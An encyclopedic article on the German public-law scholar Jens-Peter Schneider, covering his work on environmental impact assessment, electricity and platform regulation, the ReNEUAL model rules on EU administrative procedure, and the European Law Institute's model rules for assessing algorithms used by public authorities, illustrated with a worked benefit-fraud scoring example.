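# Jens-Peter Schneider: administrative law, ReNEUAL and rules for algorithms in public administration

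## Legal training, professorships and work on regulation

Jens-Peter Schneider is a German legal scholar who holds a chair of public law at the University of Freiburg. He writes about the steps public authorities must follow before making decisions, how they collect and share information, and how the state supervises industries such as electricity and telecommunications. He coordinates ReNEUAL, a network of scholars that wrote a model law on EU administrative procedure, and was one of the reporters for the European Law Institute's 2022 model rules on algorithms in public administration. Both texts offer lawmakers wording for problems they have yet to settle, as the EU has no general statute on administrative procedure and authorities increasingly use software in their decisions.

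German administrative law governs dealings between public authorities and everyone else, such as granting a building permit, limiting a factory's emissions or refusing a student grant. The constitution requires the administration to follow statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) sets out how an authority reaches a decision, and the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung, VwGO) sets out how a person can challenge it in court. Fields such as environmental protection and energy also have their own statutes.

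Schneider studied law and economics in Marburg and Freiburg from 1983 to 1988, according to the curriculum vitae on the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Schneider* page. He then worked as a research assistant at Martin Bullinger's institute in Freiburg and took his doctorate there in 1990 under Rainer Wahl. He did his practical legal training, which German lawyers complete before their second state examination, in Hamburg, San Francisco and Bonn until 1993.

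### The doctorate: who finds the facts?

Schneider's doctoral thesis was about environmental impact assessment, a procedure that was new to German law. The European Community had required it in a directive of June 1985, and Germany passed a statute for it, the UVPG, in February 1990.

Schneider (1991), in *Nachvollziehende Amtsermittlung bei der Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung*, adopted a description of the environmental impact assessment as a fact-finding instrument that serves the decision on a permit. A company that wants to build a landfill, for example, first discusses with the authority what needs investigating. It then submits documents on the project, the emissions, the likely environmental effects and the planned countermeasures, with a summary for lay readers. Other authorities and the public comment. The authority writes its own summary of the effects, evaluates them, and takes the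 result into account when it decides on the permit. A forecast of serious damage does not by itself stop the landfill, because the authority decides by applying the law on permits to the facts established in the assessment.

Under section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the authority itself investigates the facts (*Amtsermittlung*, official investigation). Schneider gave two reasons for this old principle: an authority can apply the law correctly only to the true facts, and administrative statutes protect public interests that the parties must not be free to bargain away. But the new UVPG left much of the data gathering to the developer, who wants the permit. Schneider asked how far this made the developer responsible for establishing the facts, and whether the principle of official investigation still applied.

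Schneider quoted a 1974 warning by the public lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl against mistaking data collection for clerical work. Whoever selects and arranges the data is already making value judgements, which can steer or even manipulate the later decision.

Schneider's answer was a model that he called *nachvollziehende Amtsermittlung*, roughly "official investigation by retracing". The developer does the initial work, and the authority must always check what it receives. If a statute makes proof by the applicant a condition of the permit, officials may not obtain missing proof themselves. Under other duties to cooperate, they may fill gaps, but only within limits, and a developer who fails to provide what is required risks having the application rejected. Within these rules, Schneider gave officials discretion over how thoroughly they investigate. He treated their checks as the counterweight to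 the developer's influence over the file.

He also worked out some of the model's practical details. For instance, the developer can still face further demands after the early discussion about the scope of the study, but the duty to submit documents ends once the consultation of authorities and the public begins. Schneider compared the UVPG with German statutes on chemicals, pesticides, medicines and aviation, and with assessment procedures in the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. He then examined whether the model was compatible with the constitution.

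In the book, Schneider argues for a way of reading a statute. He considered case law and literature up to September 1990, weeks after the act took effect, so he had no record of how German officials applied it. The problem he chose persists, because any impact assessment written by a project's promoter raises the same doubt about who checks it. The European Law Institute's rules on algorithms also rely on an impact assessment.

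### The habilitation: electricity and regulation law

From 1993 Schneider was a research fellow at the University of Hamburg's Research Centre for Environmental Law. In 1996 he also became executive director of the university's Centre for Research in Law and Innovation under Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem. Hoffmann-Riem, later a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, supervised Schneider's habilitation, the second major thesis and examination that traditionally qualifies a German scholar for a professorship. It gave Schneider a licence to teach constitutional, administrative and European law and administrative science, according to uni'wissen (2012), the University of Freiburg's research magazine.

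Schneider's thesis dates from 1998 and was published a year later as a 606-page book, *Liberalisierung der Stromwirtschaft durch regulative Marktorganisation* (roughly, "Liberalising the electricity industry through regulatory market organisation"). Schneider (1999) compares the reform of British, American, European and German energy law, and so deals with how the law can use regulation to open a monopoly industry to competition.

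Liberalising a market can require more rules, as electricity shows. Many companies can generate and sell electricity, but nobody will build a second set of cables to every house. The owner of the existing grid therefore decides whether a rival's electricity reaches customers, which gives it a practical monopoly even after the state abolishes the legal one. If the owner also sells electricity, it has every reason to refuse rivals or overcharge them. Telephone lines and railway tracks raise the same problem. Regulation law obliges the grid owner to carry competitors' electricity on fair terms and empowers an authority to supervise access and charges. It sets these terms in advance, whereas ordinary competition law mostly applies after a company has abused its position.

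The countries Schneider compared had opened their electricity markets at different speeds. Britain had begun to break up and privatise its state electricity industry around 1990, and in 1996 the American federal regulator ordered grid owners to open their lines to competitors. Germany opened its market in 1998, the year of the thesis, but at first had no grid regulator. Instead, associations representing the energy industry and its large customers negotiated the terms of access.

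Schneider returned to those agreements in 2003. A chapter listed in the University of Freiburg's *List of English publications* (2023) treats them as a way of resolving conflicts and raises the question of their democratic legitimation, a fair question when private associations write terms that bind a whole market. Germany gave up the arrangement in 2005 and put the grids under what is now the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). Müller (2005), in *Neue Regeln für die Energiewirtschaft*, placed the German energy reform within the rise of the "regulatory state", an idea first developed in Britain and characterized by sector regulators that work independently of politicians. Germany's change of policy fits the emphasis in the title of Schneider's book, but it does not show that the book contributed to the change.

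He kept writing on the subject. *Stand und Perspektiven der Energiemarktregulierung* (2008), a chapter he wrote alone, covers the state of energy market regulation. A 2012 book he wrote with engineers and social scientists discusses how to balance renewable electricity through storage, flexible demand and larger grids.

### Osnabrück and Freiburg

After his habilitation, Schneider had offers from Bielefeld, Erfurt and Osnabrück. He chose Osnabrück, where he was professor from 2000 to 2010, dean of the law faculty in 2002 and 2003, and a director of the European Legal Studies Institute from 2003. His work there turned more towards Europe. In 2006 and 2007 he led a German-Spanish research group on the "European administrative union", a term for the way national and EU authorities carry out EU law together.

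In 2009 he received two further offers, from the University of Administrative Science in Speyer and from Freiburg. He has taught in Freiburg since 2010 and directs the public law department of its Institute of Media and Information Law. According to the University of Freiburg, his chair now covers European administrative, information and environmental law.

Since 2012 Schneider has also been legal adviser to the university's rector. The rector appoints the adviser in agreement with the Senate, the university's elected assembly. The adviser attends meetings of the Senate and the Rectorate, the university's executive, in a purely advisory role, according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Jens-Peter Schneider* page.

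In the same year he joined Friedrich Schoch as co-editor of a large commentary on the Code of Administrative Court Procedure and the Administrative Procedure Act. Schoch had founded the commentary with Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann and Rainer Pietzner. A German legal commentary explains, section by section, what a statute means, how courts have applied it and where scholars disagree. Judges and practising lawyers consult such works daily. The Schoch/Schneider commentary covers, among other topics, the duty of official investigation, the subject of Schneider's doctorate. Many authors contribute to such a work, so Schneider does not necessarily share all its positions.

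### Advice on networks and platforms

Schneider belonged to the Federal Network Agency's academic expert group on regulatory questions from 2015 to 2021, according to the University of Freiburg's *Research* page. The agency supervises electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, the industries that regulation law has traditionally covered.

His other advisory post, which concerned digital platforms, was on the "Competition Law 4.0" commission. Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economics minister, set it up in September 2018 to work out how EU competition law should respond to the digital economy. Schneider was one of nine voting members, three of whom chaired the commission; three members of the Bundestag took part without a vote. The commission met six times and delivered 22 recommendations in September 2019, which Schallbruch, Schweitzer and Wambach (2019) set out on its behalf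 in *A new competition framework for the digital economy*. The recommendations carry no individual names, so Schneider's contribution to them cannot be identified.

The reasoning resembles the argument about grids. A large platform connects sellers with buyers and sets the rules they trade under. The more users it has, the more attractive it becomes to others, so rivals struggle to establish themselves. A platform that also sells its own services can move competitors' services down the page. Competition authorities can act against such abuse, but a case takes years, and by then the market may have tipped toward one platform. The commission therefore wanted rules that apply in advance.

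The report centred on a proposed EU "Platform Regulation" for dominant platforms above a minimum size. It would forbid them to favour their own services without objective justification. It would also require them to let users move their data to another provider in real time, in a format that provider can use, and to work together with complementary services.

Another proposal would let firms planning a new kind of joint project, such as pooling data, voluntarily notify the European Commission and get an answer within 90 working days on whether the project was lawful. The members also proposed a Digital Markets Board inside the Commission to coordinate digital policy, and a temporary agency to gather knowledge about markets and technology. They advised against changing the EU's merger thresholds for the time being.

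They backed the Platform Regulation and the new agency each only by a majority, according to the chairs' own account in Schallbruch, Schweitzer and Wambach's journal article *A New Competition Framework for the Digital Economy* (2019). The opponents of the agency preferred an instrument modelled on the British market investigation that would let authorities study a market systematically over a long period.

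Germany legislated first. In January 2021 the Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*, which added section 19a to the competition act. This section allows the Federal Cartel Office to designate companies of paramount importance across markets and forbid them certain practices, including favouring their own services. The amendment also gave companies a right, under certain conditions, to a decision from the Cartel Office on a planned cooperation, similar to the notification procedure that the commission had wanted for the EU.

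The commission's work contributed to the ministry's reform, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Germany considers competition framework for the digital economy*, and the title of the government's bill included the label "Wettbewerbsrecht 4.0". But the ministry also had a separate study on abuse of market power, co-authored by Heike Schweitzer, one of the commission's chairs, and the ban on self-preferencing drew on the European Commission's earlier case against Google Shopping.

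The EU followed with the Digital Markets Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2020 and which has applied since May 2023. It contains the core of the proposed Platform Regulation, banning self-preferencing in rankings and requiring real-time data portability and interoperability. In some respects it goes further than the German commission, which wanted to cover only platforms that connect businesses with consumers and to allow them a defence of objective justification. The act also covers operating systems, browsers and messaging services, and offers no general defence of that kind. It applies to companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", without requiring proof that they dominate a market under competition law.

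It is hard to say how much of this goes back to the German report, because Schneider and his colleagues were among several groups recommending much the same thing at about the same time. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council had both encouraged the Commission to look into advance rules for digital markets, and an EU expert group had favoured such rules.

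According to the same review, by April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, and more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had built the new data portability tools into their products. The European Commission had fined Apple and Meta for breaches, and four further investigations were still open. The Commission concluded that the act was fit for purpose and needed no revision. It was judging an act that it had proposed and enforces, after only two years of full application, and it conceded that problems of implementation and enforcement had slowed progress.

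Wambach (2020), who had co-chaired the commission, told the Bundestag on behalf of the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, that uniform EU rules should eventually replace Germany's Section 19a. The section still applies alongside the European rules, even to designated gatekeepers, as Franck pointed out in a later statement to the Bundestag. He advised the Cartel Office to suspend its own proceedings where the two sets of rules overlap, and to investigate the suspected breach of EU law first.

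The institutional proposals had less influence on the Digital Markets Act, which created neither the Digital Markets Board nor the agency. It provides instead for a high-level group of existing European regulators.

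## ReNEUAL and its model law on EU administrative procedure

The Digital Markets Act has its own article on a gatekeeper's right to be heard and to see the file. The EU normally regulates procedure this way, statute by statute. A company accused of fixing prices and a farmer told to repay a subsidy may therefore have different procedural rights, although both face authorities applying EU law.

Some rules apply in all policy areas. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees good administration. It requires EU bodies to handle a person's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, hear the person before deciding against them, give access to the file and state reasons. The Court of Justice has also developed general principles, which can require a hearing even where the statute does not mention one. But the Court can develop these principles only in the cases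 that reach it, and people who do not know the case law will miss them. Craig, Curtin and colleagues (2014) gave an example from competition law in the introduction to the *ReNEUAL Model Rules on EU Administrative Procedure*. The main EU regulation on enforcement does not mention the confidentiality of communications between a company and its lawyer, which the Court has protected since 1982.

Hofmann, Schneider and Ziller write in *The Research Network on European Administrative Law's Project on EU Administrative Procedure* that even specialists may need to do considerable research to find out when an authority is allowed to withdraw a decision that benefits someone.

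### Composite procedures and shared databases

National authorities apply most EU law, and several authorities often contribute to one decision. Lawyers call this a composite procedure. For example, an authority in one country inspects a factory, an EU agency gives an opinion on the findings, and an authority in another country withdraws the product's licence, each acting under its own law.

Shared databases make it even harder to say who is responsible. Suppose an authority closes a business because of a record entered by an authority in another country. The owner can challenge the closure at home, but Hofmann and colleagues pointed out that the courts there often have no jurisdiction over the foreign authority's contribution. The foreign authority may never have issued a decision that the owner could challenge. Craig and colleagues called this gap between national and EU-level review a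 "black hole". Hofmann (2014), in *Administrative Procedures and the Implementation of EU Law and Policies*, warned that the spread of composite procedures could diffuse responsibility and endanger the right to an effective remedy.

Schneider had written about such systems in a German article of 2012, whose title called them building blocks of the European administrative union. In 2014 he co-edited an issue of the journal *European Public Law* on information exchange and contributed an article on its basic structures. Craig and colleagues listed both articles as background to the Model Rules. In 2017 he published a handbook chapter on the problems of information exchange.

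### The network

Schneider and Herwig Hofmann, a professor at the University of Luxembourg, started ReNEUAL in 2009. They coordinate it with Jacques Ziller of the University of Pavia, and it has grown to well over a hundred scholars and practitioners. In *The ReNEUAL Project*, a presentation at a Brussels conference, Schneider (2012) said the project aimed to simplify the law, fill gaps and coordinate EU and national rules better. He expressly ruled out harmonising national administrative law.

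The network set up four working groups, on rulemaking, single-case decisions, contracts and information management. Schneider co-led the groups on single-case decisions and information management. The groups first compared national procedure laws and EU statutes in fields such as state aid, telecommunications and environmental protection. They then drafted rules with explanations and revised them after discussions with judges, officials and other academics. They called the method "innovative codification", which means gathering scattered rules into one text and changing them or adding new ones where necessary.

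In July 2012 ReNEUAL signed a cooperation agreement with the European Law Institute, then only a year old. A committee of the institute's members commented on the drafts, and senior judges took part in a joint conference in Florence in February 2014. The institute never adopted the text as its own, because ReNEUAL had already been working for several years and reached the final stages before the institute could review every provision under its own procedures.

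The Model Rules went online on 1 September 2014. Translators' questions led to small clarifications in 2015, and Oxford University Press published the book, edited by Craig, Hofmann and colleagues, in 2017.

### Six books

The updated *ReNEUAL Model Rules on EU Administrative Procedure* (Hofmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2015) consist of six books and read like a draft EU regulation.

Book I contains definitions and provides that the model rules apply where EU law has no specific procedural rule and may supplement the specific rules that exist. Book II covers rulemaking by EU bodies, which would have to publish a draft, allow at least twelve weeks for comments and explain what they did with them. Book III covers decisions in individual cases, such as a fine or the refusal of a permit. Book IV covers the contracts of EU bodies and includes duties towards subcontractors. Book V sets out how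 an authority can ask for help from another authority in a different member state or at EU level. Book VI covers the more permanent exchange of information through warning systems and databases.

Schneider helped draft Books I, III, V and VI, each with at least three co-authors, and nobody outside the drafting teams can tell which articles he wrote.

**Book III** covers a decision from start to finish. The authority appoints a responsible official (Article III-7) and, unless another rule sets a different limit, decides within three months (III-9). It must investigate carefully and impartially and consider facts in favour of the person concerned (III-10). It must give reasons clear enough for the person to understand and for a court to review (III-29), and explain how to challenge the decision (III-30). Articles III-35 and III-36 set out when an authority can withdraw a decision. If the decision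 benefited someone, the authority must consider how far that person legitimately relied on it.

Article III-13 deals with the subject of Schneider's doctorate, the division of fact-finding between the authority and the parties. The parties must state the facts they know and can reasonably present. The authority must make its own further enquiries only where additional evidence or open issues are evident. Applicants can ask in advance what information they need to supply, but the authority can still demand more later. Schneider had reached the same conclusion in 1991 about early discussions with developers.

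**Book V** covers occasional help between authorities in passing on information, carrying out an inspection or delivering documents. An authority may ask for help only if it cannot reasonably do the job itself (V-2), and it must state the request's legal basis and purpose and the facts it already knows (V-3). The receiving authority must comply as quickly as possible. It may refuse if, for instance, complying would be a disproportionate burden or would reveal trade secrets, and it must refuse to send personal data where data protection law forbids it (V-4). Neither authority normally charges the other (V-6).

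Under V-5, a person has a right to know before data about them are sent, unless telling them would defeat the purpose of the request. This went beyond existing law. In *Sabou*, a 2013 case about a Czech taxpayer, the Court of Justice had declined to derive such a right from the rights of the defence.

**Book VI** has the least precedent in national law. It would require a binding legal act, the "basic act", before authorities could set up a warning system or shared database, except for pilot projects of up to two years (VI-3). The basic act names the authorities involved, their responsibilities and the purpose of the exchange. Each piece of data in an IT system has a tag showing who supplied it, where it came from and who has used it (VI-9). A supervisory authority can settle disputes between the participants and order them to comply with the law (VI-30 to VI-32).

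Books V and VI both deal with information. ReNEUAL (2014) explained that requests for help lack the safeguards that an information network needs, so authorities should not use them to build such a network informally.

### A false warning

Suppose the Dutch food authority warns in an EU database that a batch of pistachios contains a dangerous toxin. A wholesaler in Vienna has the batch in stock, and the Austrian authority considers ordering its destruction. But the Dutch laboratory has mixed up two samples.

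The EU runs a system of this kind for food and animal feed. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1715*, national contact points must submit an alert within 48 hours of receiving a report of the risk. The Commission's contact point verifies non-compliance notifications after authorities have exchanged them. With so little time, some mistakes are likely to get through.

Under Book VI, the Dutch authority is responsible for the accuracy of what it enters (VI-10). The basic act may also require a separate body to verify the warning before it goes out. Unless the act sets a stricter standard, that body checks only whether the entry is complete, legible, formally accurate and not evidently false, so it would probably miss the swapped samples. In an emergency, the warning can go out flagged as unverified and be checked afterwards (VI-14).

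The Austrian authority may not ignore the warning (VI-20). Before basing an order on it, the authority must make its own assessment and, if it has doubts, immediately consult the Dutch authority through the system (VI-21). A basic act can allow exceptions to this duty only in a limited number of justified situations (VI-23). Under Book V, the Austrians can also ask the Dutch authority to inspect the Dutch warehouse where the nuts were packed. The Dutch authority would carry out the inspection under Dutch law and report back.

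Under Book III, the authority making the decision, here the Austrian one, must hear the wholesaler. It must disclose the central issues and its main arguments, allow enough time for a reply (III-23) and give access to the file (III-22), so that the wholesaler can see the laboratory result and dispute it. If the danger is urgent, the authority may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, but it must prove the urgency.

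Book III, however, binds a national authority only if the EU statute on the subject or national law makes it applicable (III-1). Otherwise the Austrian authority follows Austrian procedure, which must satisfy the EU's general principles on fair hearings. The wholesaler would then have to rely again on the case law that the Model Rules were supposed to make easier to find.

Once the mix-up comes to light, the Dutch authority must correct or delete the entry immediately (VI-19). If nobody can establish who is right, the wholesaler can have the entry marked as disputed.

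Under Article VI-40, the wholesaler can claim compensation for the financial loss from either the authority responsible for the damage or the authority at home. If Austria pays, it can recover the money from the Netherlands, unless Austria's own use of the data broke the basic act. The wholesaler does not have to work out which country made the mistake before suing, and each authority has a financial reason to do its own checks. But the article covers unlawful data processing and breaches of the basic act, so the wholesaler might not be compensated for a false alarm that broke no rule.

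### The case for one law and the objections

The drafters thought a single law would let people find their rights in one place and spare legislators from inventing a procedure for each new policy. Craig and colleagues also expected it to reduce litigation, but they offered no figures to support this.

The most basic objection is that the EU may lack the power to pass such a law. It can legislate only where the treaties allow it, and the most likely basis is Article 298 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which refers to an "open, efficient and independent European administration" and lets the Parliament and the Council pass regulations to that end. On the narrowest reading, the article concerns only the internal workings of EU bodies. The drafters rejected this reading because the article would then add almost nothing to the rest of the treaty. A wider reading includes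 EU bodies' dealings with the public. The widest also counts national authorities as part of the "European administration" when they apply EU law. Craig and colleagues thought both wider readings legally reasonable and noted that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the question.

The network responded by limiting Books II, III and IV to EU bodies. It could not do the same with Books V and VI, because rules on cooperation are of little use if they bind only one side. For these two books, the drafters decided that the need for rules mattered more than settling the legal basis first. They also suggested alternatives, such as amending the treaties or splitting the books among several acts. Hofmann and colleagues argued more confidently that Article 298 supports Books V and VI as well.

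The limit on Book III is a large concession because national authorities make so many of the individual decisions under EU law. Hofmann and colleagues admitted that the limit weakens the protection of individuals and defended it as part of a step-by-step approach.

Other critics feared a loss of flexibility. EU legislators often experiment, and a time limit that suits grant applications may be wrong for food safety. The network responded by letting a sector statute depart from the general rules, even to a person's disadvantage, if it does so explicitly and with good reason. The European Parliament had wanted a firm minimum that no sector statute could undercut. ReNEUAL's version sets a higher standard but allows exceptions, so its value depends on how often legislators make them. The drafters relied on public scrutiny to keep exceptions rare.

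German legal tradition was a further difficulty. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act concentrates on individual decisions and does not regulate how ministries make rules, which is the subject of Book II. German law also tends to treat procedure as a means to a correct result. Under section 46 of the act, a person usually cannot have a decision annulled for a procedural error alone if the error obviously did not affect the outcome. The ReNEUAL drafters, by contrast, saw procedure as a way to put constitutional values into practice.

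They replied that they were not transferring any country's model to the EU or replacing national law. They also largely left open what should happen when an authority breaks the rules. National laws differ on this, and Craig and colleagues thought the EU courts had managed well without a statutory rule. This avoids a clash with section 46, but someone denied a hearing would still have to consult the case law to learn whether the decision would be set aside.

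### Requests from Parliament, and no law

The European Parliament took up the idea early, setting up a sub-committee on administrative law in 2011. The sub-committee heard Ziller and two other members of ReNEUAL's steering committee, Paul Craig and Oriol Mir, as experts. In January 2013 the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on the EU's administrative procedure, because with few exceptions only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The request was narrower than ReNEUAL's project. It covered individual decisions by EU bodies but not rulemaking, contracts, composite procedures or information systems.

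The Commission held hearings but made no proposal. In June 2016 the Parliament tried again and attached a complete draft regulation. Hofmann, Ziller, Mir and Diana-Urania Galetta, all from ReNEUAL's steering committee, had written preparatory studies for it, so the Parliament's support is not an independent judgment of the network's ideas. The Commission again declined to act because it was not convinced that the benefits of a general code would outweigh the costs. The Parliament returned to the subject in 2023 with a report on digitalisation and administrative law.

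ReNEUAL lists editions of the Model Rules in French, German, Italian, Polish, Romanian and Spanish, and a Japanese article from 2018. Germany's Federal Administrative Court hosted a conference on the Model Rules in November 2015, and Schneider edited the proceedings with Klaus Rennert, the court's president, and Nikolaus Marsch, a co-author of Book VI. ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, discussed composite procedures with ReNEUAL in 2013 and held seminars on the network's work in 2018 and 2021.

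Administrative lawyers from six countries examined Book III at a workshop in Rome in April 2015, which Ruffert documented in *The Model Rules on EU Administrative Procedures*. Wenander (2018) considered the rules from a Swedish and Nordic perspective in *En förvaltningslag för EU*.

The EU still has no general act on administrative procedure, and the Model Rules do not bind any authority. Legislators can borrow from them, and Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, wrote in her foreword that they would be a source of inspiration for her office's work. In 2026 the network completed a revision of its text for automated procedures.

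## The European Law Institute's rules for assessing public-sector algorithms

Under the ReNEUAL rules of 2014, an official investigates a case, hears the person concerned and explains the decision. When software makes or prepares the decision, the official may not know how the software produced its result, and one error in the program can affect thousands of people. Schneider began working on these problems in 2020 at the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit body in Vienna that drafts model rules for lawmakers.

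The project ran from May 2020 to February 2022, according to the European Law Institute's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration*. Marek Wierzbowski, a Polish lawyer and professor, chaired it. Its reporters were Schneider, the French administrative judge Marc Clément, and Paul Craig, who had also worked on the ReNEUAL rules.

In June 2020 the reporters answered the European Commission's consultation on its White Paper on artificial intelligence, which set out options for EU legislation. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of private law in Vienna, contributed the part on companies. The four wrote in their own names, not for the institute. In *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*, Schneider, Clément and colleagues pointed out that nobody had studied European authorities' use of AI as thoroughly as a team from Stanford and New York University had studied its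 use by American federal agencies. They found the debate too abstract and prone to overstating either the risks or the promise of AI.

The reporters proposed that an authority should assess each tool before using it, and look for benefits as well as dangers. Software can relieve staff of tiring routine work and treat similar cases more equally. It can also discriminate, and staff may trust it too much or too little. Companies that can afford computer scientists might reverse-engineer it and manipulate the result. The reporters mentioned an American idea for catching such failures by leaving a random sample of cases to human officials and comparing the results. They had not yet settled who should carry out the assessment, how experts and the public should take part, or how to protect secrets.

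The project team met 17 times up to November 2021, and Schneider attended every meeting. The European Law Institute's Council approved the draft on 22 January 2022, according to *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022). The draft was published after the institute's members had also approved it.

The University of Freiburg says that Schneider and Jonathan Dollinger, a research assistant who was writing his doctoral thesis under Schneider, led the drafting of the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). The *Model Rules* list a team of nine and do not attribute individual articles to anyone. Both accounts may be right, but Schneider's own contribution cannot be identified. He later became co-chair of the institute's administrative law group.

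### A fraud score goes through the procedure

Suppose a city wants to buy software that compares data on benefit claimants and gives each of them a fraud score. Investigators will visit the highest-scoring claimants at home. Merli (2022) noted in *Digitalisierung und Recht* that authorities in several countries have used automated techniques against welfare and VAT fraud. Franz Merli, an Austrian professor of public law, belonged to the project team and said his account could not be entirely objective.

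The rules apply to any computational process that makes a public authority's decision or helps a person make it (Article 2). They therefore cover the city's software even if its investigators make the final decision, or if the software is a simple formula rather than AI.

Article 1 requires an assessment before the city starts using the software if the legislature has listed such systems in Annex 1, or if a preliminary check shows at least a substantial risk. Systems listed in Annex 2 are exempt. In an imminent public emergency, an authority may start using a system first and assess it immediately afterwards, but only if delay threatens to significantly harm the system's purpose and the risk of going ahead without an assessment does not outweigh the risk of waiting. The drafters were thinking of emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic and expressly ruled out general threats of crime, so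 a rise in benefit fraud would not qualify.

**Screening.** In this example, the legislature has put fraud scores on neither list, so the city fills in a questionnaire, mostly multiple choice, in which each answer carries points (Article 4). The total determines whether the risk is low, substantial or high. Annex 3 contains sample questions and point values, but the rules set no thresholds, so the ones used here, 12 points for a substantial risk and 20 for a high one, are invented.

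The company keeps its algorithm secret, which adds 1 point. A wrongly stopped benefit adds 2 points because it is hard to reverse, as the family may have lost its flat by the time the city corrects the mistake. The city has not asked claimants what they would consider fair, so it does not get the 1-point deduction for doing so. If the remaining questions, also invented, add 15, the total is 18 and the city must carry out an assessment.

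An earlier assessment by another authority could change that. If it concerned the same system, the city would deduct 10 points, score 8 and need no assessment of its own. If it concerned a very similar system, the city would deduct 8 points and also fall below the threshold. If the system were merely similar, the city would deduct only 4 points, score 14 and have to carry out an assessment. Annex 3 offers the same deductions for a matching context of use, and it is unclear whether an authority may claim both.

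The drafters reasoned that a system already in wide use poses less risk, and wanted this factor to count for more than any single question. But the deduction is the same whether the other authority found the system harmless or harmful. Consulting claimants about fairness lowers the city's score by only one point.

The city must publish its answers online within two weeks, even if the result is a low risk.

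Before writing its report, the city may scope it by deciding which issues need the most attention, or ask the supervisory authority to do so (Article 5). If the authority recommends concentrating on discrimination and on how investigators treat a high score, the city can depart from this advice only if it explains why. The city must still cover the other topics.

In its report under Article 6, the city describes the software, its purpose and the data behind it. It examines how well the software works and how it affects individual rights, democracy, society, the environment and the city's own staff. It then sets out its safeguards, considers alternatives and explains why it believes the system is lawful. A standard questionnaire with 36 questions helps with this, and legislatures that want more detail can use a longer version.

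One of the 36 questions concerns accuracy, precision and sensitivity, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the software flags 500 people, including 150 of those 200.

- Sensitivity is the share of actual fraudsters that the software finds: 150 / 200 = 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are fraudsters: 150 / 500 = 30%.
- Accuracy is the share of all claimants whom the software classifies correctly: (150 + 9,450) / 10,000 = 96%.

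The company could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy even though 350 of the 500 households on the investigators' list have done nothing wrong. Article 6 also mentions accuracy across groups, so the city should check whether these mistakes mainly affect immigrant families, for example.

At the end of the report, the city determines the risk level again with better information. Suppose it now concludes that the risk is high.

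The city could hardly write such a report without the company's help, so Article 7 obliges the company to supply the necessary information and form a joint project team with the city. City staff must run the final tests on equipment the city uses. The city has to put suitable clauses into the purchase contract, because the company might otherwise refuse to help once it has been paid.

The company does not want competitors to see its code, and the city does not want fraudsters to learn what triggers a visit. Article 8 protects trade secrets, personal data and public security. The city and the company may also keep other information confidential if they justify this and weigh it against the need for transparency. The report has to explain how people can get access to the source code and training data, but the city may refuse access altogether where legitimate interests require it.

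**Experts and the public.** If the risk is high, an independent expert board first audits the report (Article 10). The supervisory authority appoints its members, who must have no ties to the city or the company. They can inspect the code and data and try out the software. They might find, for example, that the training data come only from past investigations, so the software has learned whom investigators used to suspect. They can object and recommend changes, but they cannot stop the project.

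The city then publishes its report and the audit and gives the public at least 30 days to comment (Article 11). It must ensure that the people specifically affected can take part, but a notice on the city's website may not reach many benefit claimants. The city also consults other authorities concerned, such as the data protection authority, and can choose to hold a public hearing.

Under Article 12 the city has to consider all these comments and give a reasoned final opinion in an extended report. Say it has the software retrained on a random sample of cases and goes ahead. It publishes the extended report without the secret parts and keeps it online while it uses the software and for at least a year afterwards (Article 13).

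Article 14 requires the city to review the system after six months, unless it has done so in the previous three, and then every two years. It must review the system sooner if there are signs of serious harm that the report did not foresee. If investigators have stopped questioning high scores, for example, the city updates its report and sends it to the experts. It need not consult the public again.

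An independent supervisory authority keeps a public register of screening results and reports (Article 15). A country could give this role to its data protection authority. If the city has skipped the assessment or done it badly, the authority can recommend that it stop using the software. If the city refuses, the authority can go to court or, where the constitution allows, issue a binding order. The authority cannot overrule the city's decision to use a properly assessed system, however bad the findings are.

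Claimants with a sufficient interest and non-governmental organisations that meet the legal requirements can complain to the supervisory authority (Article 16). The authority normally has three months to decide, and the complainant can go to court if it rejects the complaint or does nothing. A mother who loses her benefit after a home visit can also challenge that decision because it relied on a system that was not properly assessed, but she needs another ground if the city did the assessment properly. Merli observed that the rules let more people complain, and for more reasons, but leave national law to determine which official acts a court can review.

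### A report instead of a licence

Screening, scoping and public consultation come largely from environmental impact assessment, the subject of Schneider's doctorate. The points system follows Canada's example. Since 2020, Canadian federal bodies have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using automated decision systems. According to Dollinger's *Folgenabschätzungen für Verwaltungs-Algorithmen* (2023), this was the first binding requirement of its kind for public administration. The drafters drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public rights in environmental matters, for access to the courts.

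Most of the 36 questions derive from a checklist for trustworthy AI by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues called the group's principles a very good starting point but criticised them as partly vague, overlapping and contradictory, flaws that are acceptable in a policy paper but not in a statute. The project team therefore arranged the questions under the legal headings of Article 6. It also added new ones, including whether the authority has considered how to maximise the benefits to the public.

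The main difference from environmental law is that the city in the example, unlike a landfill operator, does not need a permit. It may even introduce a system that receives an unfavourable assessment in its own report, though it would then have to justify this in public.

The drafters thought that public authorities use such different systems that uniform requirements would be too strict for some and too lax for others. If a desirable feature, such as complete transparency, is technically impossible or too expensive in a given case, the authority can say so in its report and leave the supervisory authority, the courts and the public to judge whether the system is acceptable. Merli saw the procedure as a way to learn about a technology that nobody can yet judge well.

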